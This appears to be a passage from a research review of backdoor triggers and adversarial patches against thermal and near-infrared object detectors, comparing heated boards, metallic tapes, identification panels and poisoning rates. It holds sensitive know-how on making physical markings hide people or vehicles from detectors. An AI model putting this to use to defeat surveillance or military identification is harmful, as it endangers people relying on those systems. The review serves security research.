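Suppose the board always appears at the centre-left of the frame. A detector that learned "ignore cars near the board" would then give the same results as one that learned "ignore cars at centre-left when there is a warm board in view". The control with the wrong temperature wouldn't separate them, because both rules require a board at the right temperature. Their results would differ only if someone moved the board to the right of the frame. The first detector would then ignore cars near the board's new position, while the second would still ignore cars at centre-left or its backdoor would fail.

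There is good reason to suspect that the network learned the position rule, because training on a trigger in one place gives it no examples of following the trigger elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found in colour images that a trigger learned in one corner rarely worked at other positions. In the digital version of the range-affecting attack, the cars and backgrounds varied between images, so it is better evidence if the strip's position varied too. The roadside result therefore supports the narrower claim that a board in an agreed place can affect the cars around it in a known scene with a fixed surveillance camera.

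### The rise in clean accuracy

A backdoor normally slightly lowers a detector's accuracy on clean images. Outdoors, some poisoned models scored higher than the untampered model, by up to 9.2 points. Learning a backdoor should not make a detector better at finding ordinary cars, so something else probably differed between the models.

Chance is one possible explanation for a gap of 9 points between two models. A test set of a tenth of the images would contain 79 of 788, or 80 of 800. If each test image showed one car and the detector found 90% of them, the standard error would be about 3.4 points, or 6.7 if the 80 frames amounted to only 20 distinct views. Average precision isn't a simple proportion, so these figures are only a rough guide.

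Another possibility is that the poisoned models had more training data. If they were trained on images of the board as well as the clean images, they had seen several hundred more frames of the same parking lot or intersection, including many correctly labeled cars. The untampered model would have had only about 710 or 720 images, and a few hundred more of the same place would probably help it too. A fair comparison would give it the same extra frames, board included, with every label correct. If this explanation is right, images of the real board were also used in training, which makes the missing split more of a concern.

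In either case, the outdoor figures cannot show that the backdoor leaves clean accuracy unharmed. They suggest no obvious collapse, but differences of this size would hide a loss of 2 or 3 points, which was common in the digital tests.

### Physical triggers usually do worse than digital ones

The thermal attacks were about as successful outdoors as on the computer, which is unusual. Dunnett and colleagues, for example, found that their attacks on traffic-sign detectors were less successful with real triggers. They trained the detectors on images with a blue square added digitally, then tested them on separate photographs of signs with a real trigger attached. With YOLOv5, deleting labels made 65% of the signs disappear in the digital test and 36% in the photographs, while the success rate for relabelling fell from 97% to 82%. With DINO, the success rate for disappearance fell from 94% to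 70%.

Relabelling on Faster R-CNN was an exception, at 96% and 94%, but the detector still reported the true class for 99% of the signs in the photographs.

The thermal trigger may have lost so little because it is easier to reproduce. A blue square changes colour with the light and the camera's white balance, while a heated board appears as a plain shape whose main property is its grey level, which the attacker can adjust. The outdoor thermal test may also have been easier. Dunnett and colleagues used photographs from a different dataset than their training images, whereas Yin and colleagues took their clean training and test images, and perhaps their triggered ones, from the same outdoor recordings.

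The thermal test was also small by the standards of the field. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) reports testing a backdoor with a natural trigger in visible light on as many as 19 videos and 11,800 frames in varied scenes. Yin and colleagues had 960 images with the trigger across both attacks, all taken with one type of camera at air temperatures within 2 degrees of each other. They don't report testing on another day or in another season, so a model could have learned the grey levels of a board at 36.8°C in those particular scenes, and the same board might have quite different grey levels on a cold morning.

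## What do infrared adversarial patches and visible-light backdoors add to the evidence?

Yin and colleagues tested their heated signboard in a few scenes, with one camera model and at two temperatures. Two related lines of research cover more conditions, though neither tests a thermal backdoor. Some researchers have put physical heat patterns in front of thermal detectors that nobody had tampered with, which shows whether a real warm or cold shape can change a detector's output. Others have planted backdoors in colour-image detectors and filmed real triggers from many distances and angles, which shows how a detector responds to a learned marking as its distance and angle change.

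### Four heat patterns against untampered detectors

In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) describe what they believe was the first physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector. People held up a 35-centimetre cardboard square fitted with small light bulbs. A lit bulb appears in a thermal image as a bright spot whose temperature profile closely fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, so the team could simulate any arrangement of bulbs. An algorithm adjusted the positions of 22 simulated spots to reduce the YOLOv3 detector's confidence that a person was present as far as possible.

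At first, the algorithm set every pixel freely. This worked better in digital tests, lowering average precision by 74.57%, compared with 64.12% for the spots. But the resulting pattern was full of fine grey noise that would have been hard to reproduce with heat.

Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, used aerogel, an insulating material that looks dark against a warm body. An aerogel patch has nearly the same grey level all over, so their algorithm adjusted only its shape and its position on the body. With no limit on which pixels the algorithm could cover, the patches hid every person in the digital test, but the covered pixels formed a texture like a QR code. The researchers then added loss terms that favour a small covered area and penalise isolated pixels. This produced a solid shape that a person could cut out, but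 the success rate fell to 93.60%.

In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023) attached warm blocks at about 53°C and cold ones at about 24°C to the inside of people's clothing. Their algorithm needed the detector's output but not its weights. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, a later study with the same lead author, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to find one arrangement of curved cold patches that would hide anyone who wore it. They present this as the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors, although Zhu and colleagues had also optimised their bulb pattern over many people at once.

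All four teams ran physical tests on YOLOv3.

| Heat pattern | Conditions | Effect on detection of people |
|---|---|---|
| Bulb board | 3–15 m, up to 45° either side of the front | Average precision fell by 34.48% |
| Insulating patch | 4 m, from the front | 94.67% success |
| Insulating patch | 4 m, 30° either side of the front | 83.38% success |
| Insulating patch | 6 m, from the front | 77.25% success |
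| Hot and cold blocks | 3.8–8.6 m, from front, side and back | 40.8% to 100% success |
| Universal cold patches | 4.8–6 m | 100% success |
| Universal cold patches | 8.4 m | 85.29% success |

Wei and colleagues describe their patch as effective "within 60°", meaning up to 30° to either side of the front. The attack success rate was 87.70% outdoors and 76.70% when the person sat down. Moving the camera back by two metres reduced success more than turning it by 30°.

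The results for the hot and cold blocks are less regular. From 60° to one side, the success rate was 45.8% at 5.4 metres but 77.8% at 7 metres, so single figures from this test are probably not very informative. At 8.6 metres and 120°, the attack succeeded 86.4% of the time even though the detector's average precision was 100%. Both can be true if average precision counted low-confidence boxes that the success test ignored. In that case, the detector was still finding these people, and a lower confidence threshold would have included those detections.

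The 2026 study reports an overall physical success rate of 92.59%, although its rates at the seven distances average about 95%. It also tested nine detectors, but only digitally. On one dataset, the success rate ranged from 89.91% on Faster R-CNN to 20.20% on DETR, a transformer-based detector, even though the algorithm optimised a separate pattern for each detector.

These tests took place at very short range for a surveillance or military camera, and only Wei and colleagues tested a vehicle. The detector they attacked, which was designed for aerial images, missed the patched vehicle in 696 of 750 video frames (92.8%).

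Even a high success rate per frame may not keep someone hidden. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that a surveillance system usually tracks people over time, so it may recover a person it missed in one frame. At 30 frames a second, an attack that succeeds in 85% of frames still lets the detector find the person in four or five frames every second.

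### How much of the effect comes from covering the target?

Zhu and colleagues had people walk the same path once with the bulb board, once with a blank board of the same size and once with no board, to separate the effect of the bulbs from that of covering part of a person. Each condition gave 1,853 frames. The blank board lowered average precision by 14.91%, more than two-fifths of the bulb board's effect.

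Wei and colleagues ran a similar check digitally. The success rate was 54.16% when they kept the patch's learned location but used plain shapes such as squares and triangles, 59.68% when they kept the learned shape but placed it randomly, and 0% when they kept neither.

Random markings did much better in the 2023 study of hot and cold blocks. With seven blocks of the size used in the physical test, random placement hid 44.6% of people in digital images and optimised placement hid 49.2%. With ten larger blocks, the rates were 74.2% and 76.8%. Yet seven of the smaller blocks cover at most about 3% of a person's bounding box, assuming the box is two and a half times as tall as it is wide.

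One possible reason for the difference is that scattered blocks break up a body's outline almost wherever they fall, while a single patch has to be in the right place. Wei and colleagues also tested only on people the detector had found with high confidence, who are probably harder to hide.

These controls partly make up for the missing control in Yin and colleagues' digital tests. Their grey block is a small, plain shape, so the nearest comparison is the plain patch in a random place, which hid nobody from the detector. Covering part of the car is therefore unlikely to explain a success rate of about 97%. But people and cars have different heat patterns, and the result for scattered blocks shows that covering a small area does not always have a small effect.

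Grey level matters for patches as well as for backdoors. In the 2023 study, the darkest blocks hid 73.89% of people, but blocks close to the people's own grey level hid only 28.09%. Mid-grey blocks also performed worst in Yin and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different measures, but in both, the detector probably had trouble telling the marking from the object beneath it. However, Zhu and colleagues found that blank patches had similar effects whatever their grey level.

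Both of Hu's studies also had higher success rates in physical tests than in digital ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The hot and cold blocks averaged 93.0% from the front in the physical test and 49.2% in the digital test, and the universal patches had rates of 92.59% and 62.42% respectively. This is most likely because the physical tests were easier, with a few people close to the camera instead of varied street scenes. Neither study reports a physical test with randomly placed blocks or patches, so it is unclear how much of the 93% depended on the optimised pattern.

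### Why a T-shirt worked where a chessboard failed

In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) trained colour-image detectors to miss anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. They took about 500 images of volunteers wearing the shirt in blue, black or yellow, and left out only the bounding boxes around people in blue. The black and yellow shirts were counterexamples, much like the blocks at the wrong temperature in the thermal study. The trained detectors also detected people wearing the shirt in colours that had not appeared in training.

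The test videos show rooms, a corridor, a car park entrance and a busy basketball court, at distances of up to 10 metres. On YOLOv3, the average success rate was 97.88%. The detector found the wearer as usual when they walked away from the camera and the bear was out of sight.

Ma and colleagues achieved part of this robustness by adding 50 training images taken in poor light or from further away. Without those images, the average success rate was 85.88%, and in one video from the basketball court it was 58.17% instead of 100%.

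Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had much less success with fixed patterns in *Detector Collapse*. Their backdoor disrupts detection across the whole image, either flooding it with false boxes or making the detector miss nearly everything. They filmed each trigger at five positions between 1 and 5 metres from the camera, and at five viewing angles, with 100 frames for each. A chessboard pattern worked in 82.79% of frames at the second-nearest position, 31.72% at the middle one and none at the farthest. It worked in 93.08% of frames at the middle angle, but in only about 16% at either extreme.

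A real basketball did better in a test where the team trained the detector on images in which an image generator had drawn basketballs of varied appearance. The success rate was 98.01% at the middle distance and 40.50% at the farthest, and it stayed above 58% at every angle.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixed patterns make poor physical triggers, but the shop-bought T-shirt that Ma and colleagues used also has a fixed pattern, and it worked at up to 10 metres. The way the training images showed each trigger may be a better explanation. Ma and colleagues used photographs of people moving about in the real shirt. Zhang and colleagues pasted the same chessboard into every poisoned image, at half strength and an eighth as wide as the image. A real chessboard is opaque, and at 5 metres it looks a fifth as wide as it does at 1 metre, so it mostly appeared at sizes the network had never trained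 on. The basketball test changed both the object and the variety of the training images, so we can't tell which change helped.

Liu and colleagues found the same sensitivity to size in a digital test. They trained a DETR detector on a trigger 50 pixels wide in one corner of the image. An opaque trigger succeeded 87% of the time at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels.

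In the thermal study, the grey block scaled with the car's bounding box, so the training images showed it at many sizes. A plain rectangle also has no squares or drawing to blur at long range, although it still looks narrower from the side. But each basic model was trained with the block at only one grey level. Ma and colleagues had to add training images to cover changes in lighting, and the nearest equivalent in a thermal image is a change in grey level.

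On Faster R-CNN, poisoned data alone gave an average success rate of 14.26%. The rate reached about 94% only when the attackers also altered the training process. Ma and colleagues attribute the low rate from poisoning alone to the detector's sampling of background regions, which seldom picks up the unlabelled wearer.

Yin and colleagues' attacks on Faster R-CNN nevertheless succeeded 84% to 90% of the time with poisoned data alone. The poisoning rate may explain much of the difference, because Yin and colleagues altered 20% of their training images, while poisoned images made up only about 3% of Ma and colleagues' training set. If so, the thermal attack might work far less well on Faster R-CNN at the low poisoning rates that were enough for YOLOv5.

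### Attempts to make triggers less fragile

Liu and colleagues vary their trigger, a mug, during training. In a preliminary test with a pasted patch, alternating the patch between two places in the image raised the average success rate across all positions from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.43%, depending on the two places. Most of the gain was close to those places, so the full method, *DETOUR*, uses many places.

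This requires an attacker who controls the model's training and supplies the finished model. The attacker also poisons 30% of the images to change labels and 70% to make objects disappear. Someone who can only slip tampered images into a dataset could copy the variety but probably couldn't poison as many images.

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) replace the marking with a spatial relation between two objects, such as a person under an umbrella. The rule uses only the bounding boxes. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box must lie within the width of the umbrella's box. The attacker searches a dataset for images that already fit the rule and changes only their labels. The team found 1,779 such images among the 118,287 in COCO.

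The umbrella trigger was filmed at distances of 1 to 17 metres, from all sides, and in light ranging from indoor to strong sun. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time in difficult conditions, and more than 95% of the time when the positions of the person and umbrella varied. Lighting should matter less for this trigger because the relation between the bounding boxes of the person and umbrella stays the same when the colours change.

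The method has two drawbacks. The attack works only if at least 0.9% of the training data already fit the rule, and anyone who walks under an umbrella can set off the backdoor. A relation between two objects might also still hold in a thermal image when temperatures change, provided both objects remain visible, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Other work tries to make the trigger switchable. *FIGhost* (2025) marks traffic signs with fluorescent ink that is invisible in ordinary light and glows under ultraviolet light. When the ink is not glowing, the camera records an ordinary sign, so the network does not have to distinguish the trigger from a close imitation. A heated plate at the wrong temperature is usually still visible as a plate of the same shape, which is why Yin and colleagues needed counterexamples. Thermal attacks on untampered models can also be switchable. Dela Cruz and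 colleagues describe heat-activated clothing that targets visible and thermal cameras together.

### Why a patch's success rate is not a trigger's

An adversarial patch relies on a weakness the detector already has, so the bulb positions and the outline of the aerogel mattered, and a pattern tuned to one detector may do little to another. When Zhu and colleagues tried their YOLOv3 pattern digitally on two other detectors, average precision fell by 11.60% and 25.86%, less than the 29.69% drop a blank patch caused on YOLOv3. Optimising the pattern against several detectors at once increased those drops to 35.28% and 46.95%.

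A trained trigger can be much plainer than an adversarial patch, as two digital results show most clearly. In Wei and colleagues' test, a patch of a single grey level, placed at random, hid nobody from an untampered detector. In the other test, a plain grey block hid or relabelled about 97% of cars when the detector had been trained to respond to it. The targets and datasets differ, but the gap is very wide.

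Ma and colleagues list success rates of 90% to 99% for their backdoor, compared with 17% to 64% for earlier visible-light patches and patterned T-shirts. These figures might suggest that a trained trigger should always do at least as well as a patch, but the researchers call the comparison qualitative because the videos differed and the earlier work attacked an older version of YOLO.

Results from different types of detector contradict that conclusion. In digital thermal images, the universal cold patches hid 90% of people from Faster R-CNN, 62% from YOLOv3 and 20% from DETR. But when Dunnett and colleagues deleted the labels of marked traffic signs, the attack nearly always failed on Faster R-CNN and worked best on DINO, which, like DETR, is transformer-based. The tasks are too different to compare success rates directly, but a detector that is easy to fool with a patch can evidently be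 hard to backdoor by poisoning, and vice versa, so a patch's success rate gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for a trigger's.

The physical results of the patch studies are much more relevant to thermal backdoors. Bulbs, aerogel, and warm and cold blocks all produced shapes that a thermal camera recorded clearly enough to change a detector's output, in some cases outdoors. Zhu and colleagues used the same camera model as Yin and colleagues, the HTI-301, while each of Hu's two studies used a different one. These results make it more plausible that the heated signboard worked because the detector responded to it, rather than to a peculiarity of one recording. Attacks on near-infrared cameras, which mostly record reflected light, do not add to this evidence.

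The patch studies are less informative about temperature over time. The cold patches in the 2026 study stayed at about 24°C for up to 10 hours, but a constant temperature does not guarantee constant contrast. If the patch and clothing had the same emissivity, a 24°C patch would look dark against 30°C clothing but nearly vanish against 24°C clothing. The problem is larger for a trigger on a vehicle, because sun and night air can change a metal panel's temperature much more than a coat's.

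## Could coatings, reflective tapes or identification panels act as triggers?

A heated plate needs power, and its temperature changes with the wind and sun. Metallic tape works without power because it changes how much heat radiation a surface emits and reflects. Armies and police forces already mark vehicles this way so that their own thermal cameras can pick them out. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of such a marking as a backdoor trigger for a thermal detector. The case for a passive trigger therefore rests on the physics of the markings, on attacks that used foil and film against untampered detectors, and on the experiments with digital blocks and heated boards.

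### Cold panels on friendly vehicles

*Technology continues to combat friendly fire casualties* (Pollachek, 2010) reports that direct friendly fire caused about 24% of US casualties in Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq. The US Army and Marine Corps began fielding the Joint Combat Identification Marking System in 1995 and had fielded more than 80,000 sets by 2010. Ground troops look for its combat identification panels through thermal sights, and aircrews look for its thermal identification panels. The system also includes Phoenix, a near-infrared light visible through night-vision goggles.

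Combat identification panels stand out because they emit so little thermal radiation, although an official whom Pollachek quotes calls them "passive emitters". Armorama's *The Skinny on Combat Identification Panels*, an article on a scale-modelling site, gives their size as about 61 by 76 centimetres. They are either flat or slatted like a venetian blind, and low-emissivity tape on one side makes them look like a cold spot on a hot vehicle. The other side has ordinary military paint, so a crew can switch the marking off by turning the panel round. The thermal identification panel also looks cold. Webbingbabel's *Combat ID Thermal Panel (CIDT Panel)* (2016), a post on a hobby blog, explains that the panel's brown side reflects radiation from the sky.

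British police cars use a civilian version of thermal identification panels. Helicopter crews cannot read ordinary roof numbers at night, partly because the numbers are usually as warm as the roof under them. Light and dark materials also have similarly low reflectivity at thermal wavelengths (O'Keefe, 2005, *Materials to enable vehicle and personnel identification from surveillance*). The defence company QinetiQ makes a film that solves this problem with a metal mirror under a filter. The filter blocks visible light but lets thermal infrared through, so a thermal camera overhead records a reflection of the sky. QinetiQ's *Case Study* (2018) puts the apparent temperature of a clear sky at about −60°C and says that crews can identify individual vehicles by number. According to its maker, then, a passive marking can have a shape that is legible from the air.

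### A panel is only as cold as what it reflects

A simplified calculation shows how much these markings depend on the sky. Suppose tape with an emissivity of 0.3 is at 300 K (27°C). Adding its emitted and reflected radiation gives an apparent temperature of

(0.3 × 300⁴ + 0.7 × Tₛ⁴)^¼

where Tₛ is the apparent temperature, in kelvin, of whatever it reflects. Under a clear sky at 233 K, the result is 259 K, or −14°C. Under low cloud at 283 K, it is 288 K, or 15°C. The tape itself hasn't changed temperature, but it looks 29 degrees warmer. Cloud has this effect because its droplets absorb and emit thermal infrared well, so a low cloud radiates almost as strongly as the air around it.

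Detection depends on the contrast between the tape and the paint around it. The table shows the same calculation for paint with an emissivity of 0.9 at the same temperature.

| What both surfaces reflect | Tape | Paint | Tape compared with paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky at 233 K | 259 K | 295 K | 36 degrees colder |
| Low cloud at 283 K | 288 K | 298 K | 10 degrees colder |
| Trees and haze near the horizon at 290 K | 293 K | 299 K | 6 degrees colder |
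| Sunlit ground at 310 K | 307 K | 301 K | 6 degrees warmer |

The contrast is roughly the difference in emissivity, here 0.6, multiplied by the difference in temperature between the surface and what it reflects. In the last row, the surface is colder than what it reflects, so the marking appears warm instead of cold.

These are broadband approximations. Clear, dry air emits little between about 8 and 13 micrometres, so a long-wave camera usually measures a colder sky than a broadband calculation gives. That probably explains part of the gap between the 233 K in this example and QinetiQ's figure of about 213 K (−60°C). Space is only about 3 degrees above absolute zero, so even QinetiQ's figure must be mostly due to radiation from the air, or perhaps to the bottom of the camera's scale.

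QinetiQ advertises its film as working in all weathers. If the film has an emissivity of 0.1 and lies on a roof at 300 K, its contrast with paint falls from about 67 degrees under a −60°C sky to about 14 degrees under low cloud. A helicopter crew could easily see a 14-degree difference, so the claim is plausible for human observers. But a detector trained only on panels that appear black might not respond to one that appears dark grey.

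### Why the side of a vehicle is a poor place for a mirror

The sky is coldest overhead, where a line of sight passes through the least air. At 30° above the horizon it passes through twice as much, and at 10° almost six times as much. Near the horizon there is so much air that the sky appears almost as warm as the air itself. A flat mirror on a roof reflects the cold part of the sky to a camera above it. On a vertical door, the same mirror reflects whatever is behind a camera at its own height, such as trees, buildings or the warm lower sky, and the contrast drops to a few degrees.

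Tilting the mirror back makes it reflect a colder part of the sky, because the reflected line of sight turns by twice the tilt. A mirror leaning back by 30° would show a camera at its own height the sky 60° above the horizon. A surface made of small tilted facets could do this while lying flat against the door. In the example above, a tape that reflected the 233 K sky from a vertical door would look 40 degrees colder than the paint, instead of 6. The slats on some combat identification panels may serve this purpose, though Armorama does not explain what they are for.

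A directional surface works only from some angles, however. A drone looking down at the side of a vehicle would see the ground reflected in an untilted panel, and the panel could look warmer than the paint on a hot day. If an attacker trained a detector on dark rectangles seen from the road, the trigger might therefore not work from the air.

The angle matters less when the vehicle is hot. If the hull is at 330 K (57°C) and both surfaces reflect a horizon at 290 K, the paint appears to be at 327 K and the tape at 304 K. The tape looks 23 degrees colder, even without reflecting cold sky, because heating the hull raises the paint's emission much more than the tape's.

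*MEC-Patch*, the study of patches for combined visible and infrared detectors, argues that a pattern built from materials of different emissivity keeps its relative contrast when the temperature changes, because every part brightens or dims by the same factor. This is true of emission alone, where a surface with an emissivity of 0.3 always sends the camera a third as much radiation as one with an emissivity of 0.9. But once reflection is included, the ratio also depends on the surroundings. The tape in the table sends 59% as much radiation as the paint under the clear sky, 87% under cloud and 108% beside the sunlit ground.

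The researchers tested their patch in simulated snowfields, deserts and cities at night. It fooled the detectors 53.5% to 59.0% of the time, compared with no more than 1.4% for random patches. But the simulation sets each material's infrared brightness from its emission, which builds in much of the stability the tests were meant to demonstrate.

### Foil and film against untampered detectors

Attacks on untampered detectors show that low-emissivity materials can produce a usable shape in real thermal images. The most relevant study, *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used aluminium film on two real cars. It reports an emissivity of about 0.1 for the film and about 0.8 for the car's surface. An algorithm chose the stickers' shapes so that a Faster R-CNN detector would miss the car from every side.

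Zhu and colleagues sampled 3,688 images from 30 videos, recorded in ground-level and underground car parks on a sunny day at about 25°C. With the engine running, the detector missed 91.49% of the cars with optimised stickers, 6.21% of those with randomly shaped stickers and 0.66% of those with none. After the engine had been off for an hour, it still missed 88.42% of the cars with optimised stickers. They suggest that the rate dropped slightly because the pattern was less distinct on the cooler car.

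The success rates combine underground and outdoor images, so they don't show how well the stickers worked when there was little contrast. Separate results for the underground images could have shown this, because a car park ceiling is much warmer than a clear sky. If the bodywork had cooled to the temperature of the concrete, the stickers should have nearly vanished.

The randomly shaped stickers are more relevant to triggers than the optimised ones, because a trigger doesn't need an optimised shape. They rarely hid a real car from Faster R-CNN, so if a tampered detector missed most cars with a plain piece of foil, its training would probably be the cause. This may not hold for every detector, because in the digital tests YOLOv3 missed 50.00% of cars with random shapes, compared with 25.15% of unmarked cars.

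Chen and colleagues tested patches of aluminium foil and insulating tape on people. One pattern succeeded 94.45% of the time indoors, 82.42% in front of vegetation and 52.78% in a city. Warm walls and pavements probably weren't the main reason for the lower rate in the city, though they might have weakened the contrast. The foil must still have been visible enough there, because a different pattern in the same materials succeeded 80.43% of the time. A pattern designed for vegetation succeeded only 31.03% of the time in the city. The match between an adversarial patch's pattern and the background can evidently matter as much as the material.

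The team also built a panel of 24 elements whose emissivity changes by 0.32 when the voltage changes. The light and dark elements differed by only 2 to 3°C in apparent temperature. By the rule of thumb above, the surroundings they reflected were only about 6 to 9°C colder than the panel. A difference this small is expected for an upright panel facing buildings and vegetation, and is much less than that between a warm roof and a clear sky. Even so, when the pattern suited the setting, the panel's success rate was 82.35% in front of vegetation and 56.25% in the city.

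Other materials combine low emissivity with an ordinary appearance. In *Multispectral Invisible Coating*, Kim, Yu and Ro laid two transparent window films over printed clothing to fool a detector that uses both colour and thermal images. The films had emissivities of 0.06 and 0.4 and let through about 70% of visible light. In digital tests, the thermal pattern alone reduced average precision from 94.4% to 80.9%, while the thermal and colour patterns together reduced it to 12.1%. A thermal marking may therefore not work by itself on a detector that also uses colour.

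With the colour pattern in place, a thermal pattern with two grey levels lowered average precision by 59.2 points, and one with three lowered it by 82.3. A backdoor trigger would probably need only two levels, one for the marking and one for the surface around it, since a plain block was enough in the digital thermal experiments.

Kelly, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes low-emissivity paints in the visual camouflage colours of the Australian forces. These paints are meant to make vehicles less conspicuous, but they could also form a patch that only a thermal camera can distinguish from the paint beside it. The patch's contrast might depend on the camera's waveband. For example, a film described in *Structural-color-enabled multispectral heterostructure for infrared and laser camouflage* (2025) has an emissivity of about 0.2 in the mid-wave band and 0.4 in the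 long-wave band. If the surroundings appeared equally cold in both bands, the film's contrast with paint of emissivity 0.9 would be about 40% greater in the mid-wave image.

### Would a detector learn a passive marking as a trigger?

Coatings, reflective tapes and identification panels could probably act as triggers if they keep a clear contrast. Yin and colleagues showed that detectors can learn a backdoor from plain digital blocks, including dark ones, and the metal-film car stickers produced dark shapes on a real vehicle. Neither study tested metal film as a backdoor trigger. A large mirror-like panel may look less uniform than a grey digital block, because it can reflect a bright cloud at one end and clear sky at the other, or show the outline of a tree.

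The main difficulty is that the attacker can't set the tape's grey level. Yin and colleagues could set theirs with a heater, but the tape's depends on the sky and the surroundings. Poisoned images would have to show the marking at many grey levels, perhaps including some lighter than the paint. But a detector that responds to any rectangle somewhat lighter or darker than its surroundings will also respond to many hatches, windows and vents.

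Passive markings are also harder to switch off. *FIGhost*, the study of fluorescent ink on traffic signs, objects that physical triggers in general affect every detector that sees them until someone removes them. A reversible identification panel avoids this problem because it can be turned to its painted side. That side should look much like the hull if the two are at the same temperature, so the network would need fewer counterexamples than with a heated board. But a panel hanging in a bracket, away from a hot hull, would still show up as a cooler rectangle.

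### Near-infrared tape is a different case

Some markings called "infrared", such as the Phoenix light, work only in the near infrared. So does reflective tape, which needs a light source near the camera.

In *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used retroreflective tape against cameras that light a scene with LEDs around the lens, at a wavelength of about 850 nanometres. The tape sends light back towards its source, so it looks bright to the camera from almost any angle, even if it is black to the eye. Black plastic tape reflects little near infrared and looks dark. Most dyed clothing loses its colour and texture at this wavelength, which makes the tape stand out more.

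Niu and colleagues divided a digital model of the body into 31 parts. They fixed the head, hands and feet as black and let each of the other 26 parts be black or white, which gave about 67 million possible patterns. A genetic algorithm searched these for patterns that lowered a YOLO-based detector's confidence, using only the detector's output. They report that tape on real clothes reproduced the attack.

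In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs. The signs look normal to a human driver, but cameras without an infrared filter record the pattern, and recognition systems then miss the sign or classify it as a different one. The success rate reached 100% in some conditions, and the tests included a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h.

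Both attacks targeted models that nobody had tampered with. *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (2023) provides better evidence for a near-infrared backdoor. It tests networks that label each pixel using colour images, near-infrared images or both. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data and describe all their attacks as highly successful. This suggests that a network can learn a backdoor when its input includes near infrared, which is unsurprising given the results in colour.

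None of this applies to thermal cameras, which have no lamp for the tape to reflect. Retroreflective tape with a plastic face probably has an emissivity close to that of paint, in which case it would hardly show on a painted door at the same temperature.

### Could a detector learn the panels by accident?

Identification panels might also mislead a detector without anyone planting a backdoor. They are meant to appear on one side's vehicles. If the thermal images in a training set show them mostly on those vehicles, the network may learn to predict the label from the panel.

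Suppose 90% of the friendly vehicles in a dataset have a cold panel, and 1% of the hostile ones have something that looks like it, such as a bare metal hatch. Seeing a panel then multiplies the odds that a vehicle is friendly by 90. If a vehicle has a 95% chance of being hostile judging by shape alone, the panel changes the odds from 19 to 1 against its being friendly to about 4.7 to 1 in favour, or an 83% chance. This assumes that panel and shape are independent within each class. Weighing the panel this heavily would lower a network's loss on ambiguous vehicles in such a dataset, even though the network doesn't calculate odds explicitly.

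A detector using this shortcut could mistake a hostile vehicle with a panel-like patch for a friendly one, or a friendly vehicle whose panel had fallen off for a hostile one. The second error is realistic because Pollachek mentions new mountings to keep the panels attached, a response to experience in Iraq and Afghanistan.

An accidental shortcut would probably be weaker than a planted backdoor. When an attacker deletes or changes labels, only the trigger predicts which trucks are affected. In the accidental case every label is correct, and the shape of the hull predicts it too. The panel is most useful to the network when the hull is small, blurred or partly hidden. The problem would also be harder to spot, because a check of the labels would find no errors.

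Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) provide indirect evidence in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* that ordinary objects can act as triggers. They searched two large collections of colour photographs, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that already appear together, and linked two object classes more strongly the more images they share. A class with strong links to many others is a candidate trigger. In Open Images, for example, jeans often appear with skateboards, guitars and motorcycles.

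Wenger and colleagues then changed the labels of images that contained the trigger and trained classifiers on them. The models behaved like ones trained on photographs taken specially for a backdoor attack. An object in everyday photographs can therefore be consistent enough to serve as a trigger, even though nobody designed or placed it for that purpose. But because the researchers changed the labels deliberately, the experiment doesn't show that a network would learn a backdoor from correctly labelled images. They also tested image classifiers rather than detectors.

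They avoided poisoning classes that often appear together, because the model might link the wrong object to the attacker's label, harming both the attack and the model's accuracy. It is unknown whether thermal detectors form similar accidental associations with identification panels, since there appears to be no published study of how often the panels occur in military training data or how a detector responds when one is removed. A simple test would compare a detector's output on the same vehicles with the panels' tape side and painted side facing out.

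An attacker could also deliberately choose a standard panel as the trigger and so avoid having to mark any vehicle. But the panels are common enough that they might also appear in the buyer's clean test images. Each vehicle the backdoor hid in those images would lower the measured accuracy, and all the missed vehicles would show the same cold rectangle.

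## Would a trigger still fire at another hour or in another season?

Yin and colleagues filmed their heated board when the air was at 30 or 32°C. On a frosty night, a board at the same temperature would stand out far more from the car beside it, and on a hot afternoon it might look darker than the car's paint. A marking's contrast over a day is fairly predictable from physics, but how a backdoored detector would respond is much less certain, because the published measurements concern ordinary people, vehicles and drones.

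### How a scene warms and cools

In steady sunshine, a surface settles at a temperature of roughly

Tₐ + αG/h

where Tₐ is the air temperature, α the share of sunlight the surface absorbs, G the strength of the sunlight, and h the heat each square metre loses for every degree the surface is above the air. For a car panel in light wind, h is around 15 watts. In sunlight of 600 watts per square metre, a black panel (α = 0.9) settles 36 degrees above the air and a white one (α = 0.2) 8 degrees above. A wind strong enough to double h halves both figures, so the difference between the panels falls from 28 degrees to 14.

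At night, a surface facing a clear sky radiates more heat than it gets back. If the net loss is 75 watts per square metre, the surface settles about 5 degrees below the air temperature. This is why frost can form on a car roof when the air is above freezing.

Stored heat delays all these changes. A panel completes about 63% of a change in a time equal to its heat capacity per square metre divided by h. This is about 4 minutes for steel 1 millimetre thick, 80 minutes for armour 20 millimetres thick, and more than three days for a metre of well-mixed water. After sunset, a car door therefore follows the air temperature closely, while thick asphalt stays warm well into the night. A passing cloud can cool the door noticeably while barely cooling a tank's hull.

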